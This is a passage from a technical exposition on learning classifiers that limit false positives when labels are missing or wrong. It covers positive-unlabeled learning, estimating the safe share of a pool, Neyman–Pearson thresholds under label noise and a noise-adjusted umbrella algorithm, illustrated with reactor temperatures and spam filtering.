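A third cause is the way the pool is collected. The formulas assume that it is a random sample of all cases, drawn separately from the verified ones, but often inspectors verify some of the safe cases in a log and the pool is whatever remains. Suppose 90% of the log is safe and the inspectors verify half of the safe cases. Only 82% of the remaining cases are then safe. A rule that approves 99% of safe cases and 19% of unsafe ones approves about 84% of the remainder, so a user who still sets p to 90% estimates a false-positive rate of −46%, which the correction changes to zero.

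Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found this mismatch in many published comparisons. They fixed it by adding the verified cases back into the pool during training. On one task with small photographs, this raised the accuracy of the uncorrected estimator from 80.2% to 85.9%. The change helped most of the methods that rely on the formula, but not in every test.

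Wang and colleagues' benchmark covers 17 methods on four data sets, and no method was best on all of them. Dist-PU with the fix was the most accurate on the photographs, at 87.1%, but it reached only 72.0% on a second image task, where the best method reached 78.8%. Some early methods did nearly as well as much newer ones. They also report that many earlier studies chose their settings using labelled examples from both classes. A user who had such examples could train a classifier in the ordinary way, so those results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on real PU problems.

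The main comparisons use accuracy and other measures that treat the two errors roughly equally. None of the methods guarantees that false positives stay below a limit, so users who need to avoid one kind of error can't rely on the benchmark to choose a method. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) starts from the same two estimators and adapts the loss to classes of very different sizes.

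### Why the safe share can't be measured

A false-positive rate can't be negative, so for every rule p is at most U/T. For the rule in the table, this upper bound is 91/99, or 91.9%. The lowest bound over all possible rules is the maximal mixture proportion, the largest share of the pool that could be safe given the distribution of the verified cases.

Suppose that p is 90% in the example with two normal curves. A rule with its threshold at 1.65 gives a ceiling of 90.8%, and one with its threshold at 3 gives 90.1%. Stricter thresholds bring the ceiling closer to the true value, but only 16% of safe cases score above 3, so the learner has less data from which to estimate the ratio. Estimators of p have to balance the looser ceiling from a low threshold against the smaller sample from a high one.

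Even a perfect estimate of the maximal proportion may be higher than p. Suppose that 90% of the pool is safe, and that the rule in the table approves 19% of the other cases. Now suppose instead that 88% is safe, and that a further 2% consists of unsafe cases that follow exactly the same distribution as the safe ones. The rule approves 99% of these disguised cases, so its overall false-positive rate is

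(10 × 19% + 2 × 99%) / 12 = 32%.

The pool looks the same under either description, so no amount of data can show which is true. The maximal proportion is correct only if the unsafe distribution is not itself a mixture that includes the safe distribution, a condition Blanchard and colleagues call irreducibility. It holds when there are regions where safe cases outnumber unsafe ones by an arbitrarily large factor.

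Two normal curves with equal spread satisfy the condition, because safe cases increasingly dominate at higher scores. If the unsafe scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, however, unsafe cases dominate at both extremes, and about 13.5% of the unsafe distribution has the same shape as the safe one. When p is 90%, an estimator with unlimited data converges to 91.3%. A rule with its threshold at 3 approves 2.3% of unsafe cases, but the formula gives 0.16%, too low by a factor of 14.

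The bias always has this direction for a rule that favours safe cases, because the maximal proportion can't be lower than the true share. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) also shows that, without assumptions about the distributions, a finite sample of verified safe cases and a pool can prove that at least a certain share of the pool is unsafe. Except in special cases, such as a finite set of possible inputs, it can never prove that at most a certain share is. Some estimators converge on the maximal proportion as data accumulate, but at any sample size they are still far off for some distributions.

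A user who knows nothing about p can therefore rely only on the pool approval rate U, which is an upper bound on the false-positive rate for any rule that approves safe cases more often than unsafe ones. Keeping U below 5% keeps the false-positive rate below 5%, but if 90% of the pool is safe, the rule can then approve at most 5.6% of safe cases. To approve many more, the user needs outside evidence for a lower bound on p, which then replaces p in the formula.

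### When inspectors choose what to verify

Inspectors rarely verify cases at random. They may prefer runs that are easy to judge, and a rule will tend to approve those more often than other safe runs. Suppose the rule in the table approves 99% of verified cases but only 97% of all safe cases. With p at 90%, its true false-positive rate is 37%, but the formula gives 19%.

The probability correction also fails when the chance of verification varies from case to case, because a low prediction may then mean that a case is probably unsafe, or only that inspectors seldom look at cases like it. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* calls the usual assumptions very strong and proposes a weaker one, which lets the chance of verification depend on a case's features. Under this assumption, a learner needs to know something about how that chance varies.

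The problem is easier when some rule in the class is perfect. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) analyzes a method that Bing Liu and colleagues introduced in 2002. Without requiring p, the method picks the rule that approves the fewest cases in the pool among those that approve all the verified cases.

In the reactor with a dangerous band from 69 to 71 degrees, the safe runs lie between 60 and 69 and between 71 and 82, and the class allows two intervals. The closure of the verified runs is then just those runs. With a pool spread evenly from 50 to 90 degrees, the method approves everything from the lowest verified run to the highest except the widest gap between neighbouring runs, because that gap holds the most pool cases. With 100 verified runs and a large pool, the chance that any other gap is wider than the dangerous band is less than 0.3%.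 If another gap were the widest, the rule would approve the whole dangerous band.

Unlabelled data allow the learner to approve far more, but the learner gets only the ordinary PAC guarantee, which limits just the total error. The numbers of verified and unlabelled cases needed both grow roughly as d/ε, where d is the VC dimension. Mansouri and Ben-David show that this many verified cases are necessary, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that, for classes that no learner can handle from safe examples alone, the number of unlabelled cases must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε.

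The method still works when verification is selective, but it needs about 1/r times as many verified cases, where r is the lowest ratio, across all regions, of the share of verified cases in a region to the share of safe cases there. The required pool stays the same size. If every kind of safe run makes up at least a tenth as large a share of verified runs as it does of safe runs, the method needs at most about ten times as many verifications. If inspectors never visit some kind of safe run, r is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

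Verified cases can be much less useful when they come from a different population, such as a test plant. Mansouri and Ben-David construct a problem with k measurements, each between 0 and 1, in which the class has VC dimension one and safe and unsafe cases always lie well apart. The number of examples needed still grows exponentially with k. With ten measurements, a separation of at least a ninth, and ε and δ both at 5%, their lower bound is about 68,000 examples.

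### What an unknown safe share costs

When no rule is perfect, p matters even for total error. Suppose every run has the same temperature, and either 90% or 10% of the runs are safe. The verified cases and the pool are identical in both situations, because they contain only that temperature. A learner that approves it is wrong 10% of the time in the first situation and 90% in the second. Rejecting it reverses these figures, so whichever it chooses, the learner may err nine times as often as the best rule. Mansouri and Ben-David show that this factor is the worst possible, apart from sampling error. A user who fears only false positives has to reject in this example.

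A rough value of p is enough to control total error. If the user sets p to 90% and the truth is 88%, the bound on the learner's error rises by a factor of only about 1.05. In the table above, the same mistake makes the false-positive rate look 13 percentage points lower than it is, so good overall accuracy doesn't show that p is accurate enough for a safety limit.

The pool may also misrepresent the population where the rule will be used. Lee and colleagues allow for this in their smoothed analysis, as long as no set of cases is more than 1/σ times as common in the real population as in the pool. They prove that every class with finite VC dimension that contains a perfect rule is then learnable from roughly (d + log(1/δ))/(εσ)² examples from each source. If half the pool is irrelevant, σ is 1/2 and this number is four times what it would be with a perfect pool. They also treat a looser version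 of the condition on the pool.

Approving as few pool cases as possible no longer works here. Suppose the pool contains thousands of start-up runs at exactly 62 degrees, a safe temperature that the plant rarely uses afterwards and that no inspector happened to verify. The learner would use its one gap to exclude 62 degrees, so it would approve the dangerous band. Lee and colleagues instead solve a series of constrained problems, and show that the learner must be allowed to output rules from outside the class.

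Inspectors who pick cases at random must check about n/p of them to find n safe ones, where p is the fraction of cases that are safe. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) gives the first formal bound on the number of labels needed when the learner chooses which cases to check. Its main term is larger than the corresponding bound for CAL by a factor of the disagreement coefficient. It is not known whether this factor can be avoided.

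### Verified unsafe cases

Verified negatives are more useful than verified positives to a user who fears false positives. Suppose a plant has records of confirmed accidents and near misses, plus a log of unchecked runs. The share of verified unsafe cases that a rule approves estimates its false-positive rate directly, without p. The learner must still find the rule that approves the most safe cases within the limit α, although it has no verified safe cases.

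Blanchard, Lee and Scott proved that it can simply approve as many pool cases as possible. Their paper treats the verified class as "nominal" and the other class as "novel", which here means unsafe and safe. The proof takes a few lines. Let T be a rule's approval rate on safe cases and F its false-positive rate, and let T* be the highest approval rate within the limit. Assume that some rule reaches T* with a false-positive rate of exactly α. For any rule within the limit,

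U = p × T + (1 − p) × F ≤ p × T* + (1 − p) × α.

The best rule reaches the right-hand side, so no rule within the limit approves more pool cases. Conversely, if p is above zero, any rule that reaches the right-hand side must have T = T*. The learner can therefore get the best approval rate on safe cases by maximizing approvals in the pool within the limit, without knowing p.

This is now a Neyman–Pearson classification problem with the pool in place of the safe class, so the umbrella algorithm applies unchanged. The many unsafe cases in the pool don't affect the limit, but they make it harder to learn good scores.

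If a rule within the limit approves one percentage point less of the pool than the best rule, it may approve up to 1/p points less of the safe cases, so the same shortfall can matter more when p is small. If a tenth of the pool is safe, that is up to ten points.

Without an unlabelled pool, the usual method is to approve cases that look unlike the known unsafe ones. This is optimal only if safe cases are spread evenly over the range where unsafe cases occur. With the two normal curves and a 5% limit, it approves scores above 1.96 or below −1.96 and accepts 52% of safe cases instead of the possible 64%. If safe scores instead cluster around 0, where unsafe scores are also most common, with a standard deviation of 0.1, it approves practically none of them. A pool would contain more cases near 0 than the unsafe class alone would produce, and a rule that approves a narrow band there would accept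 47% of safe cases at the same limit.

If the pool contains no safe cases, it has the same distribution as the verified unsafe ones, and the method can only guess. Blanchard and colleagues suggest adding a small number of artificial, evenly spread cases to the pool. The learner then approves unusual cases instead of guessing, and if the pool does contain safe cases, the real data outweigh the artificial ones.

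Finding verified unsafe cases may also take less work than estimating p. If a tenth of the log is unsafe, inspecting about 590 random runs yields around 59 unsafe ones, enough to calibrate a 5% limit with a 5% tolerance. If only 1 run in 1,000 is unsafe, the same calibration takes about 59,000 inspections.

The guarantee still requires the verified unsafe cases to be a random sample of all unsafe cases, which accident records seldom are. Suppose that one in six unsafe cases is of a kind nobody investigates, and that the rule approves all of these. A rule calibrated to a 5% false-positive rate on the recorded kinds then has a true rate of about 21%.

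## What do wrong labels do to each promise?

Verified cases help only if their labels are correct. Inspectors misread gauges, clerks record the wrong result, and some damage appears weeks after an inspector has labelled a run safe. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites evidence that roughly 5% of the labels in real data sets are wrong. Some of the promises can fail because of a single wrong label, while others hold even when many labels are wrong.

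In what follows, inspectors "record" a case as safe or unsafe, and the learned rule "approves" or "rejects" it.

### Models of wrong labels

The simplest model of wrong labels, random classification noise, comes from Angluin and Laird. Each correct label flips independently with the same probability η, which is below one half.

Class-conditional noise has two rates. Let a be the probability that inspectors record an unsafe case as safe, and b the probability that they record a safe case as unsafe. The usual condition is that a + b is less than 1, so one of the rates may exceed one half. If either rate is zero, the noise is one-sided. (Treating an unchecked pool as unsafe, as many PU methods do, creates one-sided noise in which a is zero.)

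With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label varies from case to case. Im and Grigas (2023) point out in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that this makes the noise rate hard to estimate. Diochnos gives the example of cases near the boundary between the classes, which human experts may misjudge because they look alike. Massart noise is a restricted version in which every case's chance of a wrong label stays below a fixed bound that is less than one half.

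In adversarial models, someone chooses the errors. Under malicious noise, an adversary has a fixed chance of controlling each example and may replace both the case and its label. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole sample before picking which examples to corrupt. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two.

### Why total error survives random flips

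Suppose every label flips with probability η. A rule disagrees with a record if the record is right and the rule is wrong, or if the record is wrong and the rule is right. The share of records it disagrees with is therefore

(1 − η) × error + η × (1 − error) = η + (1 − 2η) × error.

With 10% of labels flipped, a rule with a true error of 5% disagrees with 14% of the labels, and a rule with a true error of 10% disagrees with 18%. The noise raises every rule's apparent error and shrinks the differences between rules, but it never changes their order. Diochnos stresses that this is true even if no rule in the class is perfect. The learner can still pick the rule with the fewest disagreements, but it needs more data. In his bound for finite classes, the number of examples grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the noise rate. This factor is about 1.6 for 10% noise and 25 for 40%.

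A pointwise-competitive classifier, which agrees with the most accurate rule whenever it answers, keeps its promise for the same reason.

With false positives, however, wrong labels can make the safer of two rules look worse. Suppose half of all cases are safe and 10% of labels flip. Rule A approves 40% of all cases, all of them safe. Rule B approves only 5%, but a fifth of those are unsafe. A's recorded joint false-positive probability is 4%, because a tenth of the safe cases it approves carry the wrong label. B's is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4%, or 1.3%. B therefore looks about three times as safe as A, although only B approves unsafe cases.

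Under class-conditional noise, even the order by total error can change. Write FP and FN for a rule's true joint error probabilities. Apart from a constant that is the same for every rule, its disagreement with the records is

(1 − 2a) × FP + (1 − 2b) × FN.

Class-conditional noise therefore works like changing the penalties for the two kinds of error. If inspectors record 40% of unsafe cases as safe and make no other mistakes, a false positive counts only a fifth as much as a false negative. If they record more than half as safe, approving unsafe cases lowers the learner's measured error. The relabelling method for reliable learning deliberately uses this effect by setting b just below one half, so that false negatives hardly count.

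A heavy penalty on false positives can make a learner reject every case if some safe cases are wrongly labelled unsafe. Suppose approving an unsafe case is penalized 99 times as heavily as rejecting a safe one. The learner then approves a case only if it is more than 99% likely to be safe. If inspectors record 2% of safe cases as unsafe, even a certainly safe case has only a 98% chance of a "safe" label. A learner that treats the records as correct therefore approves nothing, however much data it has. In general, this happens when the fraction b of safe cases recorded as unsafe exceeds 1/(1 + w), where w is the penalty ratio.

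### One wrong record and the closure

After safe runs at 64, 71 and 77 degrees, the closure algorithm approves the range from 64 to 77. If someone then records an unsafe run at 88 as safe, the range stretches to 88, and no later example can shrink it. Similarly, an unsafe case violates at least one true condition on a checklist, so recording it as safe makes the learner permanently remove that condition.

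Suppose 0.1% of the runs recorded as safe are really unsafe. The chance that n such records are all correct is 0.999ⁿ. For the table, also suppose that the true safe range is 60 to 82 degrees, that all temperatures from 50 to 90 are equally likely, and that the wrong records are random unsafe runs.

| Runs recorded as safe | Chance that all are correct | Safe cases missed (mean) | Unsafe cases approved (mean) |
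|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 74% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.2% | 21% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.07% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.02% | 80% |

More data makes the catastrophic error worse here, contrary to what a user would expect. Blanc and colleagues mention that a learner can withstand even adversarial noise simply by using so few examples that the sample is probably clean. To miss 1% of safe cases on average, the closure algorithm needs records of 199 runs. For a 95% chance that all 199 are correct, at most about 1 record in 3,900 may be wrong.

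An adversary can do more than this. Diochnos retells a proof by Michael Kearns and Ming Li that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if the malicious noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or higher. Suppose 99% of runs take place at 70 degrees, which is known to be safe, and 1% at 80 degrees, whose status is unknown. An adversary who controls 1 record in 101 enters a run at 80 degrees with the wrong label each time. The records then show 80 degrees as safe and as unsafe equally often, whichever is true, so an ordinary learner has to guess. A learner that only has to avoid false positives can reject 80 degrees and lose at most 1% of its approvals. But to notice the contradiction it has to use records with both labels, and the closure algorithm uses only those labeled safe.

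### What trustworthy unsafe records add

Simon's *PAC-Learning in the Presence of One-sided Classification Noise* studies learning from data whose labels are wrong in only one direction. It derives upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed, which match up to a logarithmic factor. The upper bound uses a strategy called Minimum One-sided Disagreement. Suppose inspectors sometimes record unsafe cases as safe but never the reverse. The strategy then amounts to rejecting every case recorded as unsafe, since those records are right, and approving as many of the others as the hypothesis class allows.

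In the reactor, this rule can extend beyond the safe range only as far as the nearest run recorded as unsafe. Suppose inspectors record a random 10% of unsafe runs as safe. With 10,000 runs, on average, the stretch between the true boundary and the nearest recorded unsafe run holds about 0.011% of cases at each end, so the rule's joint false-positive probability is at most about 0.02%. That probability falls as data accumulate. The closure algorithm, given only the runs recorded as safe from the same data, would approve nearly all the unsafe temperatures.

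The promise is weaker, because the rule may approve a few unsafe cases near the boundary. Finding the rule can also be slow. Simon notes that the strategy often leads to NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm, but he gives efficient methods for unions of intervals and for rectangles. One-sided noise is otherwise fairly mild. Blum and Kalai, in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, observe that every class learnable when labels flip at random in both directions is also learnable when they flip in only one. They observe that the same is true of parity functions, which depend on whether an odd number of chosen features are on. Diochnos describes learning parities efficiently under two-sided random noise as a central open problem that most researchers believe is hard.

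### When the true rule leaves the version space

The perfect selective classifier answers only where all the rules that fit the data agree. The proof that it never errs depends on the true rule being one of them, but if even one label is wrong, the true rule no longer fits the data.

Suppose the reactor is safe up to 78 degrees, and the data contain the five runs from before, safe at 64, 71 and 77 and unsafe at 52 and 85. Someone records a sixth run, at 80 degrees, as safe when it was unsafe. The true interval no longer fits the data, but many others do, and all of them contain every temperature from 64 to 80. The classifier therefore approves 79 degrees, which is unsafe, and reports the answer as certain.

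If the wrong record is at 88 instead, no interval fits, because the unsafe run at 85 lies in between. The user learns that some record or the class is wrong, but gets no answers.

Whether a labeling error shows up in the data depends on where it falls. Suppose the class contains only upper limits on the temperature, and inspectors record one of 100 unsafe runs as safe. The other records contradict this label unless the run is the coolest of the 100. If the mislabeled run is random, there is a 99% chance of a contradiction. But if the inspectors mislabel the run that is hardest to judge, it will probably be the coolest, because that one is nearest the boundary, and no contradiction will reveal that the classifier is wrong. In the poisoned-bottle problem, no contradiction can arise. If someone records the poisoned bottle as safe, the rule that every bottle is safe fits all the data.

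With enough data, even rare random errors make a contradiction almost certain. A strict version of the method then stops answering.

### Reliable learning trusts the record

Reliable agnostic learning assumes nothing about how labels arise, but its definition does not distinguish a case's true class from its observed label. Kalai and colleagues define a false positive as an approval of a case whose observed label is negative, so approving an unsafe case that was mislabelled as safe counts as a success.

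Suppose the sensors in the reactor can't detect the side reaction that occurs from 69 to 71 degrees, so every run in that band is logged as safe. The interval from 60 to 82 degrees then has no recorded false positives, and the learner has to do nearly as well as that interval. It meets its guarantee by approving a tenth of the unsafe cases.

Errors scattered at random do much less harm. If inspectors record a fraction a of unsafe cases as safe, at the same rate everywhere, at least 1 − a of a rule's actual false positives still appear in the records. So if the recorded joint probability is at most ε, the true one is at most ε/(1 − a), which is 1.11ε when a is 10%.

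Diakonikolas and colleagues describe reliable learning of halfspaces as a problem in which an adversary may corrupt the labels of truly negative (unsafe) cases at will, while every case labelled negative really is negative. This description could mislead a user, because their guarantee limits how often the rule approves cases labelled unsafe, but not how often it approves unsafe cases that the adversary has relabelled as safe.

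The opposite mistake, recording safe cases as unsafe, weakens the other half of the promise, which concerns the approval rate. Suppose inspectors record a random 1 in 1,000 safe runs as unsafe. Every interval that contains safe temperatures now has some recorded false positives, so the only rule with none is the one that rejects everything. The learner's approval rate is then measured against a rule that approves nothing, so, as with the two normal curves, the learner may reject everything too. Any noise rate above zero has this effect on the definition, even one wrong label in a billion.

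Actual learners deteriorate more gradually. The direct search, for example, approves as many safe examples as possible without approving any recorded as unsafe. With 1,000 examples, half of them safe, there will usually be no wrong records. With a million, about 500 wrong records are scattered through the safe range. The search has to fit its interval between two of them, and the widest gap holds only about 1.4% of safe cases.

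The relabelling method does better because it tolerates some recorded false positives. With ε at 1%, it weights a false positive 200 times as heavily as a false negative, so approving safe cases is still worthwhile if b is below 1/201, or about 0.5%. With b at 0.1%, it would still approve the interval from 71 to 82. But if the user sets ε to 0.1% for more safety, the weight rises to 2,000 and the limit on b falls to 0.05%. Since b is now above the limit, the learner rejects everything once it has enough data.

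### A Neyman–Pearson rule keeps its ranking

Neyman–Pearson classification separates the ranking of cases from the choice of a threshold. Class-conditional noise leaves the ranking intact. For a case x, the probability that the record says "safe" is

(1 − b) × Pr(safe | x) + a × Pr(unsafe | x) = a + (1 − a − b) × Pr(safe | x).

If a + b is below 1, this rises with the true probability, so a classifier that learns to predict the records perfectly ranks cases in order of their true probability. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule under any limit is still a threshold on that ranking. If a + b is above 1, the order reverses.

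Wrong labels do affect the threshold, because the umbrella algorithm sets it using the cases recorded as unsafe. Under class-conditional noise, the truly unsafe cases in this group are still a random sample of all unsafe cases, but some safe cases are mixed in. The safe cases tend to have high scores, which raises the threshold.

Take the two normal curves, a 5% limit and a very large calibration sample. Suppose 10% of the cases recorded as unsafe are really safe. The threshold t then solves

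0.9 × Pr(unsafe score > t) + 0.1 × Pr(safe score > t) = 5%,

which gives t = 2.27 instead of 1.65. The true false-positive rate is 1.2%, and the approval rate falls from 64% to 39%.

| Recorded-unsafe cases that are really safe | Threshold | True false-positive rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.65 | 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 1.70 | 4.4% | 62% |
| 10% | 2.27 | 1.2% | 39% |
| 50% | 3.28 | 0.05% | 10% |
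| 91% | 3.60 | 0.02% | 5.5% |

The last row is plausible when unsafe cases are rare. If 1 case in 1,000 is unsafe and inspectors record 1% of safe cases as unsafe, then 91% of the cases recorded as unsafe are really safe. When the classes are equally common, b must be about 11% to reach even the 10% row.

Researchers have found the same pattern in several settings. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) calls it "somewhat surprising" that Neyman–Pearson classifiers that ignore label noise still stay within their error limit, though they approve far fewer cases. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) studies conformal methods, which judge a new case by how many calibration cases score at least as high. When outliers were mixed into the calibration data, the error rate fell well below the limit and the methods detected many fewer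 outliers. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) applies such methods to the search for new particles, where the error to avoid is announcing a discovery when the data contain only background. If some real signal leaks into the background sample, the search becomes less sensitive but still controls that error.

Both conformal papers add the condition that the contaminating cases must tend to have higher scores than the rest. If safe cases with very low scores enter the calibration sample, they pull the threshold down. But if a share c of the sample is really safe and the rest represents the unsafe cases fairly, the true false-positive rate can't exceed α/(1 − c), even if every safe case scores below the threshold. With 10% contamination, a 5% limit becomes 5.6% at worst.

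### Unsafe cases that pass for safe ones

Errors in the other direction can have a much larger effect. Suppose inspectors correctly record most unsafe cases, but record as safe the fraction h that look safest, meaning those with the highest scores. The calibration sample then lacks exactly the cases that should determine the threshold. The rule approves a share α of the unsafe cases that remain, plus all the hidden ones, so its true false-positive rate is

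h + α(1 − h).

If 2% of unsafe cases are hidden, a 5% limit gives a true rate of 6.9%, and a 0.1% limit gives 2.1%, which is 21 times the limit. No limit can bring the true rate below h, the hidden share. Adding more calibration cases doesn't help either, because the same inspectors will still hide 2% of the unsafe ones.

Wrong labels also make the rule look unusually good to a user who sees only the records. On the two normal curves, the ideal rule under a 0.1% limit approves 14% of safe cases. With 2% of the unsafe cases hidden, the threshold drops from 3.09 to 2.03 and the rule approves 49% of safe cases.

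Instance-dependent noise does more damage when inspectors always miss a kind of unsafe case than when they sometimes miss it. Suppose they record as safe half of the unsafe cases that score above 2, and make no other mistakes. The other half stay in the calibration sample, so with a 0.1% limit the true rate is about 0.2%. In general, if the chance of missing an unsafe case is never more than one half, and inspectors never record safe cases as unsafe, the true rate is at most twice the limit. Massart noise meets the first condition by definition. A 21-fold violation requires a kind of unsafe case that inspectors miss nearly every time.

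That is plausible when the labels come from a system with the same blind spots as the classifier. Diochnos gives the example of pseudo-labels, which an earlier model assigns to unlabelled data. Such a model may be wrong more than half the time in some parts of the domain. An adversary who can choose which labels to change would also aim for the highest-scoring unsafe cases.

Testing the finished rule on fresh data doesn't reveal the problem if the same source labels the test cases. When the rule approves an unsafe case that is labeled safe, the test counts it as a correct approval, so the measured false-positive rate is still the promised 0.1%.

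## Can the promise be restored when labels are wrong?

Random labelling errors usually make the umbrella algorithm stricter than necessary, so it approves fewer cases. A user who knows how often the labels are wrong can recover many of the lost approvals.

### Recovering the true rate

Let m0 be the share of cases recorded as unsafe that really are unsafe, and m1 the share of cases recorded as safe that are really unsafe. Perfect records have an m0 of 1 and an m1 of 0. For any rule, the user can measure F, the share of recorded-unsafe cases it approves, and A, the share of recorded-safe cases it approves. The unknowns are the true false-positive rate R and the true approval rate T. If labelling errors strike at random within each class, then

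F = m0 × R + (1 − m0) × T

A = m1 × R + (1 − m1) × T.

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − m1 and the second by 1 − m0, then subtracting, removes T:

R = ((1 − m1) × F − (1 − m0) × A) / (m0 − m1).

This works only if m0 is larger than m1. When m1 is zero, it reduces to the formula for learning from verified and unlabelled cases, with the recorded-unsafe cases in place of the pool.

In the example with two normal curves, suppose 15% of the cases in each recorded group belong to the other class. The best threshold for a 5% limit, 1.65, approves 13.8% of recorded-unsafe cases and 55.0% of recorded-safe ones. The formula gives a true false-positive rate of (0.85 × 13.8% − 0.15 × 55.0%)/0.7 = 5%. Without the correction, the threshold would be 2.52, which has a true false-positive rate of 0.6% but approves only 30% of truly safe cases instead of 64%.

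### The adjusted umbrella algorithm

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* builds this correction into the umbrella algorithm. With m0 and m1 known, the procedure is as follows.

1. Split the recorded-unsafe cases at random into three parts and the recorded-safe cases into two.
2. Train a scoring method on one part of each group.
3. Sort the scores of a second part of the recorded-unsafe cases. These are the candidate thresholds.
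4. For each candidate, use the binomial formula to find a ceiling on F that holds with probability 1 − δ.
5. Use the remaining parts to estimate how far F overstates the true rate, which is (1 − m0)/(m0 − m1) × (A − F). If the estimate is negative, replace it with zero.
6. Choose the lowest threshold at which the ceiling minus this estimate is at most α.

If all the labels are correct, the correction is zero and the method reduces to the original algorithm. The adjusted threshold is never higher than the original one for the same scores.

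One simulation used three normally distributed features, with 10% of the labels in each recorded group wrong and both the limit and the tolerance set at 5%. The table gives results over 1,000 repetitions. The best rule when the distributions are known rejects 27.7% of safe cases.

| Records in each group | Runs over the limit, original | Runs over the limit, adjusted | Safe cases rejected, original | Safe cases rejected, adjusted |
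|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0% | 3.3% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| 500 | 0% | 4.6% | 74.3% | 51.2% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 4.9% | 66.3% | 38.7% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 4.6% | 65.1% | 37.1% |

The original algorithm never broke the limit, but it rejected nearly two-thirds of safe cases even with 2,000 records in each group. The adjusted algorithm stayed within its tolerance and recovered most of the loss. With only 200 records in each group it still did badly, partly because the three-way split leaves about 67 cases for calibration, just above the minimum of 59.

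The researchers also tested the algorithm on 4,601 emails, where the error to avoid is marking a genuine email as spam. They flipped training labels so that 5% of each recorded group was wrong, and set the limit and the tolerance to 10%. Across four scoring methods, the adjusted algorithm broke the limit in 8.0% to 9.6% of runs, and the original in at most 0.4%. The adjustment reduced the share of spam that got through from 15.2% to 12.0% with random forests, and from 31.4% to 22.6% with linear discriminant analysis. Two general methods for learning from noisy labels broke the limit in 75% to 83% of runs, because they are designed for overall accuracy and take no limit as input.

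In a test on photographs, the error to avoid was missing a vehicle. Only a fifth of the photographs showed vehicles, so making 5% of the "vehicle" labels and 5% of the "no vehicle" labels wrong meant mislabelling 20.8% of the vehicles. The adjusted algorithm exceeded its 10% limit on missed vehicles in 9.9% of runs.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. It covers a version of the algorithm that aims below the limit by a small margin, and it bounds the chance of a violation by δ plus several terms that shrink with more data. With 5% of each group mislabeled and a margin of one percentage point, two of those terms each need about 1,300 records in step 5 to fall to 1%. With no margin, as in the experiments, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. The case for using the algorithm at ordinary sample sizes therefore depends on the simulations.

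### Guessing the noise too high

Subtracting too much makes the rule approve too many unsafe cases. The next table uses the two-curve example with 5% of the cases in each recorded group mislabeled, a limit of 5%, and unlimited data. The user knows m1 but guesses the share of recorded-unsafe cases that are really safe.

| Assumed share really safe | True false-positive rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
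| 0% (no correction) | 2.5% | 52% |
| 3% | 3.9% | 59% |
| 5% (correct) | 5.0% | 64% |
| 7% | 6.3% | 68% |
| 10% | 8.6% | 74% |

Stricter limits are more sensitive to a wrong estimate of the label noise. With a 0.1% limit, assuming 6% noise when it is 5% gives a true error rate of 0.36%, and assuming 10% gives 3%, which is 30 times the limit.

Rare unsafe cases cause the same trouble. In the earlier example with 1 unsafe case in 1,000, about 91% of the recorded-unsafe cases are really safe. A user who assumes 92% gets a true rate of 13.5% against a 5% limit.

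More data doesn't help when the algorithm overestimates how many labels are wrong. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* reports a simulation with a 10% limit and a 10% tolerance in which 5% of the labels in each group were wrong but the algorithm assumed 7%. The algorithm broke the limit in 13.6% of runs with 200 records in each group, and in 46.2% with 2,000. With more data, its threshold approached one with a true error rate of about 11.7%, so violations became more frequent but stayed small.

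Estimating the noise from the same records also failed. A published estimator led to violations in 95% of runs with 2,000 records in each group, against a tolerance of 5%. Even simulated estimates centred exactly on the truth, which are too high about half the time, led to violations in about 20% of runs at every sample size, against a tolerance of 10%.

The algorithm therefore needs values that do not overstate the noise, which the researchers leave to domain experts to supply. When the true share was 5% and the algorithm was given 3%, it exceeded the 10% limit in at most 5.5% of runs. With 2,000 records in each group, it rejected 23.0% of safe cases, compared with 20.1% when given the exact noise values and 26.8% with no correction. An expert needs to supply only one figure, because zero is always a valid lower bound on m1.

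### Why the records don't settle the noise rate

Suppose 5% of the cases recorded as unsafe have scores distributed exactly like those of safe cases. Inspectors may have recorded some safe cases wrongly, or all the cases recorded as unsafe may really be unsafe, with one in twenty looking safe on every measurement. A small change in m1 makes the recorded-safe group fit the second explanation as well. In the two-curve example, a threshold of 1.65 has a true false-positive rate of 5% under the first explanation and 7.9% under the second, even though the records are identical.

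Blanchard and colleagues give two conditions that only one explanation of the records meets. The first is that m0 exceeds m1, since otherwise swapping the names of the classes would fit equally well. The second is mutual irreducibility, which means that neither class's distribution is a mixture that includes the other's. The explanation that meets both conditions also has the most label noise consistent with the records.

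As with the safe share of a pool, the share of recorded-unsafe cases that are really safe is at most F/A for every rule. In the two-curve example with 5% of each group mislabeled, a threshold of 3 approves 0.92% of recorded-unsafe cases and 15.1% of recorded-safe ones, so that share is at most 6.1%. Enough data would therefore show that a guess of 10% is too high. But no rule can show that the share is above zero, and the adjusted algorithm needs a lower bound on it to be safe.

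### Assuming a form for the likelihood ratio

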